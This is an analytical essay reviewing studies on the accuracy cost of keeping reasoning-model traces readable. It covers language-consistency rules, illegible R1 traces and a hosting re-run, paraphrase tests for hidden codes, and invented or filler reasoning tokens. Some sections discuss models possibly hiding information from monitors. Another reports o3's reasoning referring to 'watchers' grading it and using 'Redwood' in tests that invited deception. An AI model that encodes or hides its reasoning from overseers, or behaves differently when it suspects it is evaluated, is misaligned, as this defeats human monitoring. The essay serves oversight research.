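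They also examined the models with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state into the token the model would produce if that layer were the last. When the 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, its middle layers decoded mostly to tokens in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. Harder puzzles led to more Latin script in the hidden states and in the written reasoning. This suggests that requiring Hindi works against how the model processes the problem, although it doesn't show that the hidden states are English sentences.

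Much of the performance lost under single-language rules therefore seems to come from weaker skill in the required language. The fairest way to estimate the loss caused by legibility itself is to require the model's strongest language.

### What an English-only rule would cost

There was almost no language mixing to forbid when the prompts were in English. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning models in their main comparison mixed languages on 0% to 0.6% of the MATH500 problems given in English. The highest rate, for QwQ-32B-Preview, is three problems out of 500.

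Each model always output its most probable next token, so blocking Chinese tokens could not have affected a response that contained none. An English-only rule could therefore have changed at most three of QwQ-32B-Preview's answers. If all three had gone from right to wrong, its score would have fallen by 0.6 points. The rule would not have changed the scores of R1 and the models distilled from it, which did not mix languages on these prompts.

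The logic puzzles give a similar result. Confining reasoning on English puzzles to Latin letters didn't change accuracy for the 14-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 1 point for the 32-billion model and 2 points for the 70-billion model. Differences this small may be noise, because the models chose their tokens partly at random. The loss appears to grow with model size, but this is hard to interpret because the three models come from two families.

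The small model that Li and colleagues followed through training is an exception to this pattern. Its problems were in English, yet by the end of training all its responses mixed languages. Li and colleagues do not explain why, and their two larger models distilled from R1 showed no mixing in English. If the figures for the small model are right, further outcome-based training can make a model rely on mixing even when the prompt is in its best language, and an English-only rule could then lower performance by more than 0.6 points.

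These models rarely used Chinese when prompted in English, so the small drop in performance from forbidding it is little evidence of how much they could gain from reasoning without language restrictions.

### Damage from the blocking itself

Some of the 5.6-point loss on MATH500 may have arisen because the ban was new to the model. If the model is about to write "undefined" in a Chinese sentence and the experimenter blocks that word, it has to continue with a less probable token. The result may be an awkward sentence of a kind that was rare in its training data, and the effects could accumulate over a trace of about 2,000 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their blocking may have lowered performance in this way.

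Confining the models to Latin letters improved their scores on Hindi puzzles, so blocking tokens does not always do harm. The models had often reasoned partly in Hindi script when unrestricted, so the block must have excluded many tokens they would otherwise have produced. The small losses in English and French are less informative, since a block has little effect if the model would seldom produce the forbidden tokens anyway.

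The score of 5% for Hindi reasoning in Hindi script looks like evidence of damage. Weak Hindi would lower accuracy, but all three models fell to between 3% and 6%, from between 32% and 39% when they could choose. A model that knows a language poorly may still be able to reason in it by borrowing occasional foreign terms, which the block prevented.

Comparing the two mathematics experiments also suggests that training matters. Blocking English lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's score by 5.6 points, while DeepSeek's language reward had no clear effect on its model's AIME results. The models, tests and languages differed, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 5.6 points came from the block. To find out, researchers could train QwQ-32B-Preview to reason in Chinese and test it again. A simpler control, with no retraining, would be to block common Chinese words just often enough to override the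 model's first choice as many times as the English ban does. If accuracy fell by about as much, the original loss would have little to do with English.

### Asking larger models to reason in the user's language

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models in 11 languages on school mathematics, AIME problems and the GPQA science questions. An ordinary instruction to think in the user's language often failed. The models distilled from R1 followed it on only 41% to 49% of AIME problems, and mostly reverted to English or Chinese on the rest. The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the user's language, such as "By request, I will start thinking in Thai". The model could still switch later, but the share of AIME traces in the right language rose to between 87% and 98%.

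Accuracy on AIME fell for every model:

| Model | Instruction only | With an opening sentence | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.1 | 44% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 17.4% | 8.3% | 9.1 | 52% |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 27.2% | 14.4% | 12.8 | 47% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 25.5% | 17.0% | 8.5 | 33% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 31.2% | 17.2% | 14.0 | 45% |
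| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 44.8% | 29.6% | 15.2 | 34% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy shrinks as models grow but does not disappear, though whether it shrinks depends on the unit. As a share of correct answers, the loss is smallest in the largest model of each family. In percentage points, the loss in one family rises between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters and then falls, while in the other it rises slightly. The smallest model lost only 2.1 points, largely because it had few correct answers to lose.

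Results on the other tests were mixed. On GPQA, the larger Skywork model lost 13.8 points and the smaller one 3.2, so the loss grew with size by either measure. On the school mathematics problems, the largest distilled model gained 1.5 points from reasoning in the user's language, while the smallest lost 6.8. Larger models may have learned enough of each language for easy problems but not for hard ones.

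The comparison probably understates how much better the models reason in English, since nearly half of the distilled models' AIME traces were already in the user's language before the researchers added the opening sentence. On the other hand, every response was limited to 16,392 tokens, and some languages need more tokens than English to express the same thing, so a model reasoning in one of them may have reached the limit sooner. Part of the loss could therefore come from inefficient tokenization rather than weaker reasoning.

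### Keeping the user's language during training

When developers reward only correct answers, a model may stop reasoning in the user's language. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 98% to 0.3%, mostly between steps 100 and 250. Accuracy rose over the same steps and ended 17.1 points higher at 70.9%, compared with 80.8% on the English versions of the problems.

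The drift was weaker in languages with more training data. The same model kept 82% of its words in Korean and 94% in Chinese. A smaller Qwen model stayed almost entirely in Ukrainian, but its accuracy rose by only 4.9 points to 39.7%, far below the 75.4% it scored in English.

Harder problems made the drift away from Korean worse. After 1,000 steps on school problems in Korean, the small Qwen model still wrote 88% of its words in Korean when tested on MATH500. With harder problems added to the training set, it wrote 69% in Korean after 1,000 steps and 2% after 2,000. Its accuracy on MATH500 reached 46.7%, compared with 25.7% for the model trained only on school problems. Some of that gain came from the extra steps and the more relevant practice, so the experiment does not show how much came from switching to English.

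Park and colleagues then added DeepSeek's language-consistency reward. It kept the Llama model's reasoning in Ukrainian or Korean but lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10 points compared with training without it. They also put the loss at up to about 30% of the accuracy gain, which would be 5 points in the Ukrainian case. DeepSeek found a much smaller loss with the same kind of reward, probably because it tested its model in English, whereas Park and colleagues kept theirs from moving to a stronger language. They also report that once a model has drifted to another language, it is hard to restore its reasoning in the original one with further training.

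A little extra training in the required language does not solve the problem. Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 100 translated solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then reasoned in the requested language nearly every time for Thai and Telugu and about 80% of the time for Japanese, but its accuracy fell. Training on 250 solutions recovered little of the lost accuracy.

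More recent work suggests that the timing and variety of the training data matter. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, dispute the idea that reasoning in the user's language has to cost accuracy. Instead of adapting a model that had already learned to reason in English, they started from Tiny Aya, a multilingual base model with 3.35 billion parameters, and taught it to reason in many languages at once. They combined three kinds of data:

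- well over a million worked solutions in English, which taught most of the problem-solving
- translated solutions in 44 other languages, usually no more than 5,000 in each
- about 4.9 million ordinary instructions and answers in 67 languages, with the reasoning left blank

The ordinary answers are much cheaper to collect than translated reasoning, and they helped the model stay in the user's language, even in languages with no reasoning examples in the training data. English solutions were still essential for difficult mathematics. Training on a mix of all the data worked better than training on one kind after another or merging separately trained models.

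The finished model reasoned in the language of the prompt more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, on six tests that included mathematics, common sense and cultural knowledge. Mofakhami and colleagues report minimal loss in performance. In their comparison, M-Thinker-7B, a larger model also trained to reason in the user's language, did poorly at combining accuracy with consistency, and its consistency varied much more between languages.

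This is good evidence that better training can reduce the performance loss in languages other than English, but weaker evidence that the loss would disappear in a more capable model. Tiny Aya learned by imitating worked solutions rather than through outcome-based reinforcement learning, so its training did not push it to switch to whichever language earned the most reward. It is also small, and the largest losses that Qi and colleagues found were on problems that a model of its size can rarely solve in any language.

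## Reasoning traces that become unreadable during training

Some reasoning traces contain text that makes no sense in any language. OpenAI's o3, for example, has written "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in the middle of its reasoning. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards right answers regardless of wording, so text like this could spread because it helps the model reach them, or simply because nothing in training discourages it. Replacing it with readable text would hurt performance only if the strange words help the model. If they don't, removing them may even improve performance.

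### Illegible text in R1 and other models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and used an AI judge to score how illegible each reasoning trace was. R1, QwQ and R1-Zero (a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without first showing it readable examples) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models produced more legible traces. Illegibility rose with question difficulty and, among models trained in the same way, with model size.

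To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose truncated traces at a legibility threshold and had the model continue from the shortened traces as if it had written them itself (prefilling). Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible portions contribute to performance.

However, truncation also removes any readable reasoning after the cut, and the model loses the computation it would have done while writing the rest. Stopping partway hurts performance even when the reasoning is readable, so the 53% figure needs a comparison with readable traces cut at similar points.

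### The same experiment with another hosting provider

Anyone can download R1, but most researchers pay a hosting provider to run it. Jose used OpenRouter, which passes requests to these providers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 heavily, usually found its reasoning fluent, and suspected that the provider had caused the unreadable text in Jose's traces. A badly configured server can make R1 produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a jumble of tokens that looks almost random. One trace in Jose's paper includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

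In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist re-ran Jose's code with Novita as the provider instead of Targon. The test still used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without the answer choices. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o graded the traces. Both providers appear to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision is unlikely to explain the difference.

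| | Targon (original run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. Three scored 5, and the judge flagged only mild problems in them, such as repetition, convoluted chemical names and notation that a non-chemist might not know.

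The increase in fully correct answers is only about 12 out of 300 and could be chance. The drop in wrong answers, at 11.5 percentage points, is harder to dismiss. Within the original run, illegible text also tended to go with failure: 42 of the 60 traces that scored 7 or more, or 70%, led to wrong answers. On the questions whose original traces averaged 7 or more, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with Targon and 48% with Novita. (That comparison may flatter Novita slightly, since it picks out questions on which Targon's runs had gone badly.)

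The hosting explanation does not account for Jose's finding that the final answers were coherent, since a faulty server can garble the answer as well as the reasoning. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so nobody can compare either provider with an official version. Even so, R1 did at least as well without the nonsense, which is strong evidence that the model did not need the nonsense.

Jose found the re-run convincing and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Others had also told Jose that the judge gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Another post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, reports similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and relying on AI judges to detect it.

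The correction also weakens the finding about size. Jose's averages were about 3.3 for the smaller models distilled from R1 and 4.3 for R1. If R1's true score is 2.3, the largest model in that family may be the most readable, unless bad hosting raised the distilled models' scores too.

But R1 is a poor test of what outcome-based training does by itself, because DeepSeek also trained it on readable examples and rewarded it for consistent language. R1-Zero had neither, and nostalgebraist did not re-run it. Jose thinks the results for QwQ depend less on the provider, but isn't confident of this.

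### Better than no reasoning, or better than readable reasoning

Jose still defends the results suggesting that models benefit somewhat from illegible reasoning. This is compatible with the re-run, because illegible text can be better than no text but worse than readable text.

Suppose a model scores 30% if its reasoning is cut off where it becomes illegible, 60% if it continues illegibly, and 65% if it continues in plain English (these figures are invented). The illegible text helps, because removing it lowers the score by 30 points. But the legibility tax, which is the score with illegible reasoning minus the score with plain English, is −5 points. Jose's truncation experiment compares only the first two conditions, so it doesn't measure the tax.

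nostalgebraist claimed that the illegible text had not helped R1 compared with readable reasoning. He also suspects that it was no better than stopping early, but he did not test this. Jose replied that illegible reasoning would be a concern even if readable reasoning worked better, since a model might use text that people can't monitor. That is a good reason to worry about oversight, but it isn't evidence that readable reasoning reduces performance.

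Rejection sampling, which nostalgebraist mentions, is one way to measure the tax. The experimenter generates traces, discards those that a judge finds illegible and scores the rest. This doesn't change the weights or interfere with how the model samples tokens, so it avoids the problem with blocking words during generation. It takes extra computation, however. If every attempt had a 20% chance of being illegible, as in the original R1 run, the experimenter would need an average of 1.25 traces for each one kept. The actual average would be higher because illegible traces cluster on certain questions.

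Jose ran a similar test, generating 100 answers to each of 100 questions and checking whether the more legible traces were more often correct. Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. Overall, legibility and correctness had very little correlation. On many individual questions the legible traces did better or worse, but with so many questions, some of those differences would arise by chance. The result suggests that legible reasoning reduces accuracy little, if at all, on average. However, a trace may become garbled because the model is already failing to solve the problem, which would make legible text look more helpful than it is.

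### Traces that a weaker model can use

An AI judge may mistake unfamiliar notation for nonsense. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* avoids asking for an opinion by having weaker models continue partial traces. The weaker model had up to 1,024 tokens to do so before answering. The researchers repeated this at many points along each trace and calculated what they call first-order transfer utility:

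transfer utility = average of μ(x) over all points x

Here μ(x) is the weaker model's accuracy after it has read the first x% of the steps. If its accuracy is 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% at four evenly spaced points, the transfer utility is 62.5%. If its accuracy is 10% at the first three points and 100% at the last, where the answer appears, the transfer utility is 32.5%, even though the weaker model is always right by the end of both traces.

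A second measure checks how evenly the useful information is spread. Let h(x) be the share of traces on which the weaker model first gives the right answer at point x. Then

evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log(number of points)

This is 1 if first successes are spread equally over the whole trace, and 0 if they all come at the same point.

The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B. The problems came from competition mathematics, GPQA and the logic puzzles in the American law school admission test. The researchers measured transfer only on problems that all the larger models had solved, so that wrong answers wouldn't lower a model's score.

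The study concludes that the highest-performing models rank lowest on transfer utility. This is roughly true of the two GPT-OSS models but not of the ranking as a whole, in which the six more accurate models had an average rank of 6.7 and the six less accurate ones 6.3.

R1 ranked third and QwQ fourth, which seems to conflict with Jose's description of both models as often illegible. The two tests used different problems, and this one included only problems that every model solved, which probably excluded many of the worst traces. Still, when R1 and QwQ solve a problem, their reasoning is unusually useful to a weaker reader.

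Length accounts for some of the differences. Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. Longer traces tended to transfer better, perhaps because they spell out steps that a concise model skips. But controlling for length barely changed the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility, which moved from −0.39 to −0.37.

Even a strong correlation across models that differ in size, data and training would not measure how much performance a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable. The paper's confidence interval for the correlation, −0.42 to −0.36, is also too narrow to account for the uncertainty from the choice of models. It may be this narrow because the study had tens of thousands of traces, but they came from only 12 models.

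Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. In the GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 pairs, the more accurate model ranked one or two places lower for transfer utility. This is weak evidence of a trade-off in current models, but it doesn't show that training a model for transfer would lower its accuracy. When Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues trained for something similar, accuracy rose with one model and fell with another.

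### Rewording the reasoning

A trace can also look readable while carrying information that people miss. A model might, for example, use a numbered list instead of bullet points to store one bit for later. If the model relies on such a code, rewording the trace should lower its accuracy even when the meaning stays the same.

In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether paraphrasing reasoning traces makes them less useful for training. They took 10,000 correct traces on math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on either the originals or the paraphrases. The two resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on 1,500 attempts at MATH problems.

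The paraphrases were sometimes careless. In one trace, the model correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and wrote that it would double-check. The paraphrase changed this to "This is wrong" before checking the answer. Training on such text barely reduced accuracy, so the exact wording can't have mattered much.

Paraphrasing may leave part of a hidden code intact, but a rough calculation limits how much this could matter. If the paraphrases destroyed at least a fifth of any code, and the model lost a fifth of the code's benefit as a result, the whole code could add at most five times the gap between the original and paraphrased versions. That gap was about 1.4 points, so the code could add at most about 7 points, whereas reasoning as a whole added more than 50. A 5-point gap in a future model would be more worrying, because under the same assumptions a code could add up to 25 points.

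Training on an empty trace, or on one that only counted from 1 to 3,000, gave poor results, so the model needed the content of its reasoning and not just the extra computation. The researchers also deleted random words from the original and paraphrased traces before training a less capable base model on them. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, but the loss was no greater with the originals than with the paraphrases. If the original wording had contained a fragile code, the deletions would probably have lowered accuracy more with the originals.

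A reader commenting on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* proposed a stricter test, in which a second model rewrites each chunk while the first is still reasoning. The first model would then have to continue from the paraphrase instead of its own wording. However, the interruption itself can reduce accuracy. When the researchers asked the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, accuracy on MATH fell by 7%. Retraining avoids most of this problem because the model gets used to the new style.

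Paraphrasing can also improve accuracy. *Shape of Thought* found that a model learned more from human-written solutions after a language model had reworded them in a style closer to that of the model being trained. Anthropic's paraphrases also came from a language model, so they may have been easier to learn from than the originals, which could have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

Anthropic has repeated the test on later models. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the company's published tests, describes training on paraphrased reasoning, which did not reduce performance. In an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise reports that replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hinder it on mathematics problems. Anthropic concludes that the model does not use its reasoning text in unreadable ways in mathematics. It is much less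 confident that the text is complete, since a model can leave out a consideration.

These results suggest that using ordinary wording lowers Claude models' performance in mathematics only slightly, if at all. But Claude's traces were already readable, and outcome-based training may not be the only reason. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview first learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, some of whose predecessors had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. In 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error also exposed its reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. A paraphrase test on a model with stranger traces would be more informative.

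### The vocabulary of o3 and later models

OpenAI's o3 is the obvious candidate for a model whose reasoning became harder to read during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how o3's vocabulary changed during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but became more common and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading the model's work. Noticing this took extensive manual reading, because each word looks ordinary by itself.

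"Redwood" took on a similarly broad meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used its name in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment in general. In five tests that gave the model a reason to deceive, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR, a group that evaluates AI models, noticed the same pattern in GPT-5.

These words work like shorthand, with fairly consistent meanings, and a reader who knows them can follow the reasoning. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about chain of thought, compares o3's traces from before safety training to a person's private notes, which are hard for others to follow but useful to their author.

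Strings such as "disclaim disclaim" are harder to explain as shorthand. In another comment on the essay, a reader asks why an efficient code would repeat a word several times in a row, and attributes the strings to gradual drift that nothing in training discouraged. Outcome-based training can produce this kind of drift because it rewards a successful trace as a whole. If a trace contains a pointless phrase but ends in the right answer, training makes the phrase more likely, as well as the steps that helped. Jose lists such leftovers, called vestigial tokens, among the possible causes of illegible reasoning, along with deliberate concealment and other side effects of training.

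Traces from o3 before its safety training contain far fewer of these repeated strings than traces from the released model. Safety training, which included practice on example reasoning, therefore seems to have caused much of the repetition. This supports the idea that the repetition is a by-product and did not come from the pursuit of higher scores.

In another informal test, a researcher asked o3 to work out the meaning of a phrase made of odd words that it often uses. The model tried letter counts, synonyms and ciphers, began repeating the same words, and never connected its own output with the phrase it was analysing. This is only weak evidence that the words are meaningless to the model, because it might be able to use a word without being able to explain it.

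The evidence from later models is inconclusive. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's Codex 5.3 were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the sentence, as useful shorthand would, but they were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into loops. Models from other companies have outperformed o3 with much more readable traces, so o3's style isn't necessary for its level of performance. But their developers may have applied pressure to keep the traces readable, and we don't know how well those models would have performed without it.

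Even if the shorthand is useful, spelling it out should add few tokens. "Redwood" appeared at most about 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens in OpenAI's tests, so if a plain description took five more tokens each time, the trace would grow by less than 0.2%. Replacing a whole vocabulary of such words would add more, and the estimate holds only if each word has a plain equivalent the model could use just as well. Training a base model on paraphrased o3 traces, as Anthropic did with Claude's, would test this.

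## Reasoning in shortened text or invented tokens

Developers can save computation by shortening a model's reasoning, either by using fewer ordinary words or by replacing words with tokens that mean nothing in any language. Only the part of the saving that readable text can't match counts as a legibility tax, so a method that removes nine-tenths of the tokens doesn't necessarily show that the tax is large.

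*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) illustrates reasoning in invented "abstract" tokens with a word problem. A car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, and the whole trip takes four hours. How far is it from A to B? The table shows the abstract tokens next to the same reasoning in prose and as a terse draft.

| Form | Reasoning |
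|---|---|
| Prose | Let d be the distance in kilometres. The drive out takes d/60 hours, the rest takes 0.5 hours and the drive back takes d/80 hours, which must add up to 4 hours. The driving alone therefore takes 3.5 hours. With a common denominator, 7d/240 = 3.5, so d = 120. |
| Terse draft | d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4; 7d/240 = 3.5; d = 120 |
| Abstract tokens | C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F |

Anyone who knows some algebra can check the draft, but nobody can check the abstract tokens.

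### Terse drafts

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) shortened models' reasoning by changing only the prompt. They asked for at most five words per step, without enforcing the limit, and included a few examples they had written in that style.

| Test and model | Full reasoning | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 95.4%, 205 tokens | 91.1%, 44 tokens |
| GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8%, 190 tokens | 91.4%, 40 tokens |
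| Questions about dates, GPT-4o | 90.2%, 76 tokens | 88.1%, 30 tokens |
| Questions about dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0%, 173 tokens | 89.7%, 31 tokens |
| Questions about sports, GPT-4o | 95.9%, 29 tokens | 98.3%, 15 tokens |
| Questions about sports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2%, 189 tokens | 97.3%, 14 tokens |

On school mathematics, drafts used about a fifth as many tokens as ordinary reasoning, but accuracy fell by just over 4 points. On the other two tests, drafts were more accurate in three of the four comparisons. The largest saving, a factor of 13 on the sports questions, came mostly from Claude's ordinary reasoning being wordy, since GPT-4o's ordinary reasoning used only 29 tokens on the same questions.

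Drafts worked much less well without the examples. Claude scored 65.5% on GSM8K, against 90.4% with full reasoning and 61.9% with no reasoning. Four smaller models, with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, also lost 8 to 27 points on GSM8K, or a quarter to a third of their correct answers. GPT-4o lost under 5% of its correct answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little draft-style text in training. If so, training on such text might recover much of the loss, but they did not test this.

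Readable text could in principle be much shorter. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) assumes that a given model needs a minimum number of tokens to solve each problem. On mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro test, asking models to be concise cut their tokens by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Using exactly the minimum on every problem would cut them by a factor of 3.2 to 11.2 with no loss of accuracy. That is an upper limit, because a model doesn't know the minimum for a problem in advance.

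### Tokens that stand for stretches of text

Another way to save tokens is to extend the vocabulary. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) adds single tokens for phrases that recur in reasoning, such as those for checking a result or changing strategy. A reader can turn each token back into its phrase, so the trace stays readable. The saving is modest, and accuracy fell for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1.

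In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use codes that are harder to read. They train a separate network to compress each block of 16 tokens into one of 1,024 codes, and to rebuild the text from the codes and the problem. They then fine-tune a language model on worked solutions in which codes replace the beginning of the reasoning. The length of the replaced part varies randomly from 0 to 256 tokens, so the model trains on codes alongside different amounts of ordinary text.

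The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, with the average length of the responses.

| Model | Ordinary text | Codes, then text | Codes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1%, 655 tokens | 17.8%, 518 tokens | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2%, 643 tokens | 28.1%, 514 tokens | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4%, 579 tokens | 37.9%, 514 tokens | 15.0% |

The mixed traces were shorter and more accurate at every size, which suggests that reasoning only in ordinary text has a small disadvantage. They were still mostly text, though. Each code saves 15 tokens, so if the codes account for the whole saving, an average response contained only about four to nine of them. When codes replaced all the reasoning, accuracy fell by more than half. Su and colleagues think the remaining text helps the model interpret the codes.

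The lead is also less certain than it looks, because nearly 2 points of the largest model's 4.5-point lead come from four extra correct answers on a set of 30 questions. Training a model on solutions with the early steps summarised in a few plain words might have helped as much as the codes did, but the researchers didn't test this.

Su and colleagues argue that the network's ability to turn codes back into text reduces safety concerns. But each code stands for 16 ordinary tokens and, as one of 1,024 possible codes, can carry only 10 bits, less than a single ordinary token can. The rebuilt text can therefore give the gist of a step but will often get the details wrong.

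### Reasoning entirely in invented tokens

Ramji and colleagues add 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and let it write a sequence of up to 128 of them before it answers in ordinary text. The tokens start out as random vectors, so the model has to learn to use them.

Training begins with three rounds of warm-up, each in two parts. In the first part, the model is given a problem, a full written solution, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. It can use the written solution when it processes the abstract tokens, but not when it predicts the answer, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. In the second part, the model generates abstract tokens from the problem alone and is trained to give the right answer after them. After the warm-up, reinforcement learning favours abstract sequences that lead to answers another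 model rates highly.

The warm-up was essential. Without it, reinforcement learning left Qwen3-8B at 82.0% on MATH-500, compared with 82.4% before any training. Abstract models trained with both stages nearly matched models that had learned to write out their reasoning and had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The token counts below include the answer.

| Model and test | Written reasoning | Abstract tokens |
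|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 3B, MATH-500 | 73.8%, 1,587 tokens | 74.4%, 153 tokens |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 91.2%, 1,523 tokens | 89.8%, 141 tokens |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens | 90.8%, 144 tokens |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH-500 | 95.0%, 1,832 tokens | 94.6%, 167 tokens |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA Diamond | 51.5%, 1,382 tokens | 50.5%, 174 tokens |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 25.6%, 9,343 tokens | 24.4%, 3,438 tokens |

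On a test of following general instructions, the abstract models scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher than those that wrote their reasoning out. Neither the accuracy gap nor the reduction in tokens grew steadily with model size. On MATH-500, the three abstract Qwen models scored 1.4, 1.8 and 0.4 points lower than their counterparts that wrote their reasoning out, from smallest to largest, and used about one-eleventh as many tokens at every size.

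The AIME result is weak evidence about abstract reasoning on hard problems. The model used at most 128 abstract tokens per problem, so at least 96% of the 3,438 tokens were ordinary text written afterwards, and the model was probably still working in words. It does the same on a smaller scale in the paper's example about a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15, where it follows its abstract tokens by naming Heron's formula and showing how it gets the altitude from the area. The AIME scores are also consistent with 23 and 22 correct answers in 90 attempts, compared with 21 for the untrained model, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference.

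A choice among 64 tokens carries at most 6 bits, so a full sequence of 128 tokens carries at most 768 bits, which would fit in about 45 tokens from an ordinary vocabulary. The saving therefore doesn't come from packing more information into each token. Any information beyond those 768 bits has to reach the answer through the KV cache.

The choice and order of the tokens still matter. Results improved as the vocabulary of abstract tokens grew from one to 64, and shuffling the tokens lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 90.6% to 82.8%. Stopping after 32 abstract tokens lowered the score from 90.6% to 84.6%. When the model reasoned in writing instead, stopping after 32 tokens lowered its score from 92.6% to 80.8%. A model trained to write over a thousand tokens has barely started after 32, so this last result doesn't show how well a terse draft would do.

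### Filler tokens

If a model writes only dots before it answers, the dots contain no information about the problem, so any benefit must come from the extra computation the model does at those positions. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a task where this computation is enough to improve the model's answers.

In the 3SUM task, a model gets a list of items made of digits, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in each position, ignoring tens. Here, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. One method is to add up every pair, then look for a third item that completes the sum. A small Llama model with 34 million parameters learned to do this over a row of dots and got every answer right. Without dots, the same design failed on longer lists, even with five times as many training steps.

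The model learned to use the dots only because its training also included examples with the pair sums written out. Those sums don't depend on each other, so the model can compute a different one at each dot. Examples in which each step depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, did not teach the model to use dots. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots can't fully replace written reasoning because they let a model do more work in parallel but don't add to the number of steps it can do in sequence.

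Earlier large models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler tokens, but newer ones do. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems when the model could not write out its reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's score on 2-fact addition from 27.3% to 35.6%, and that filler helped only when it came after the question. Moving the KV cache entries at the filler positions from one example to another swapped the answers, so the models were computing at those positions.

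These gains are measured against answering immediately, so they are not evidence that reasoning in natural language hurts performance. When Ramji and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use repeated pause tokens, it scored 78.6% on MATH-500, while the model without this training scored 82.4% reasoning in words. The pause tokens cut its output from 1,205 tokens to 142.

### How much of the saving requires unreadable tokens

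Ramji and colleagues did not compare abstract tokens with terse drafts, but one of their baselines comes close. They trained a version of each model on problems and final responses with the long reasoning removed. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 394 tokens of ordinary text, enough for a short worked solution. These are the results before any reinforcement learning:

| Qwen3 8B trained on | Accuracy | Tokens |
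|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 89.8% | 1,522 |
| Short ordinary responses | 85.8% | 394 |
| Abstract tokens | 88.0% | 173 |

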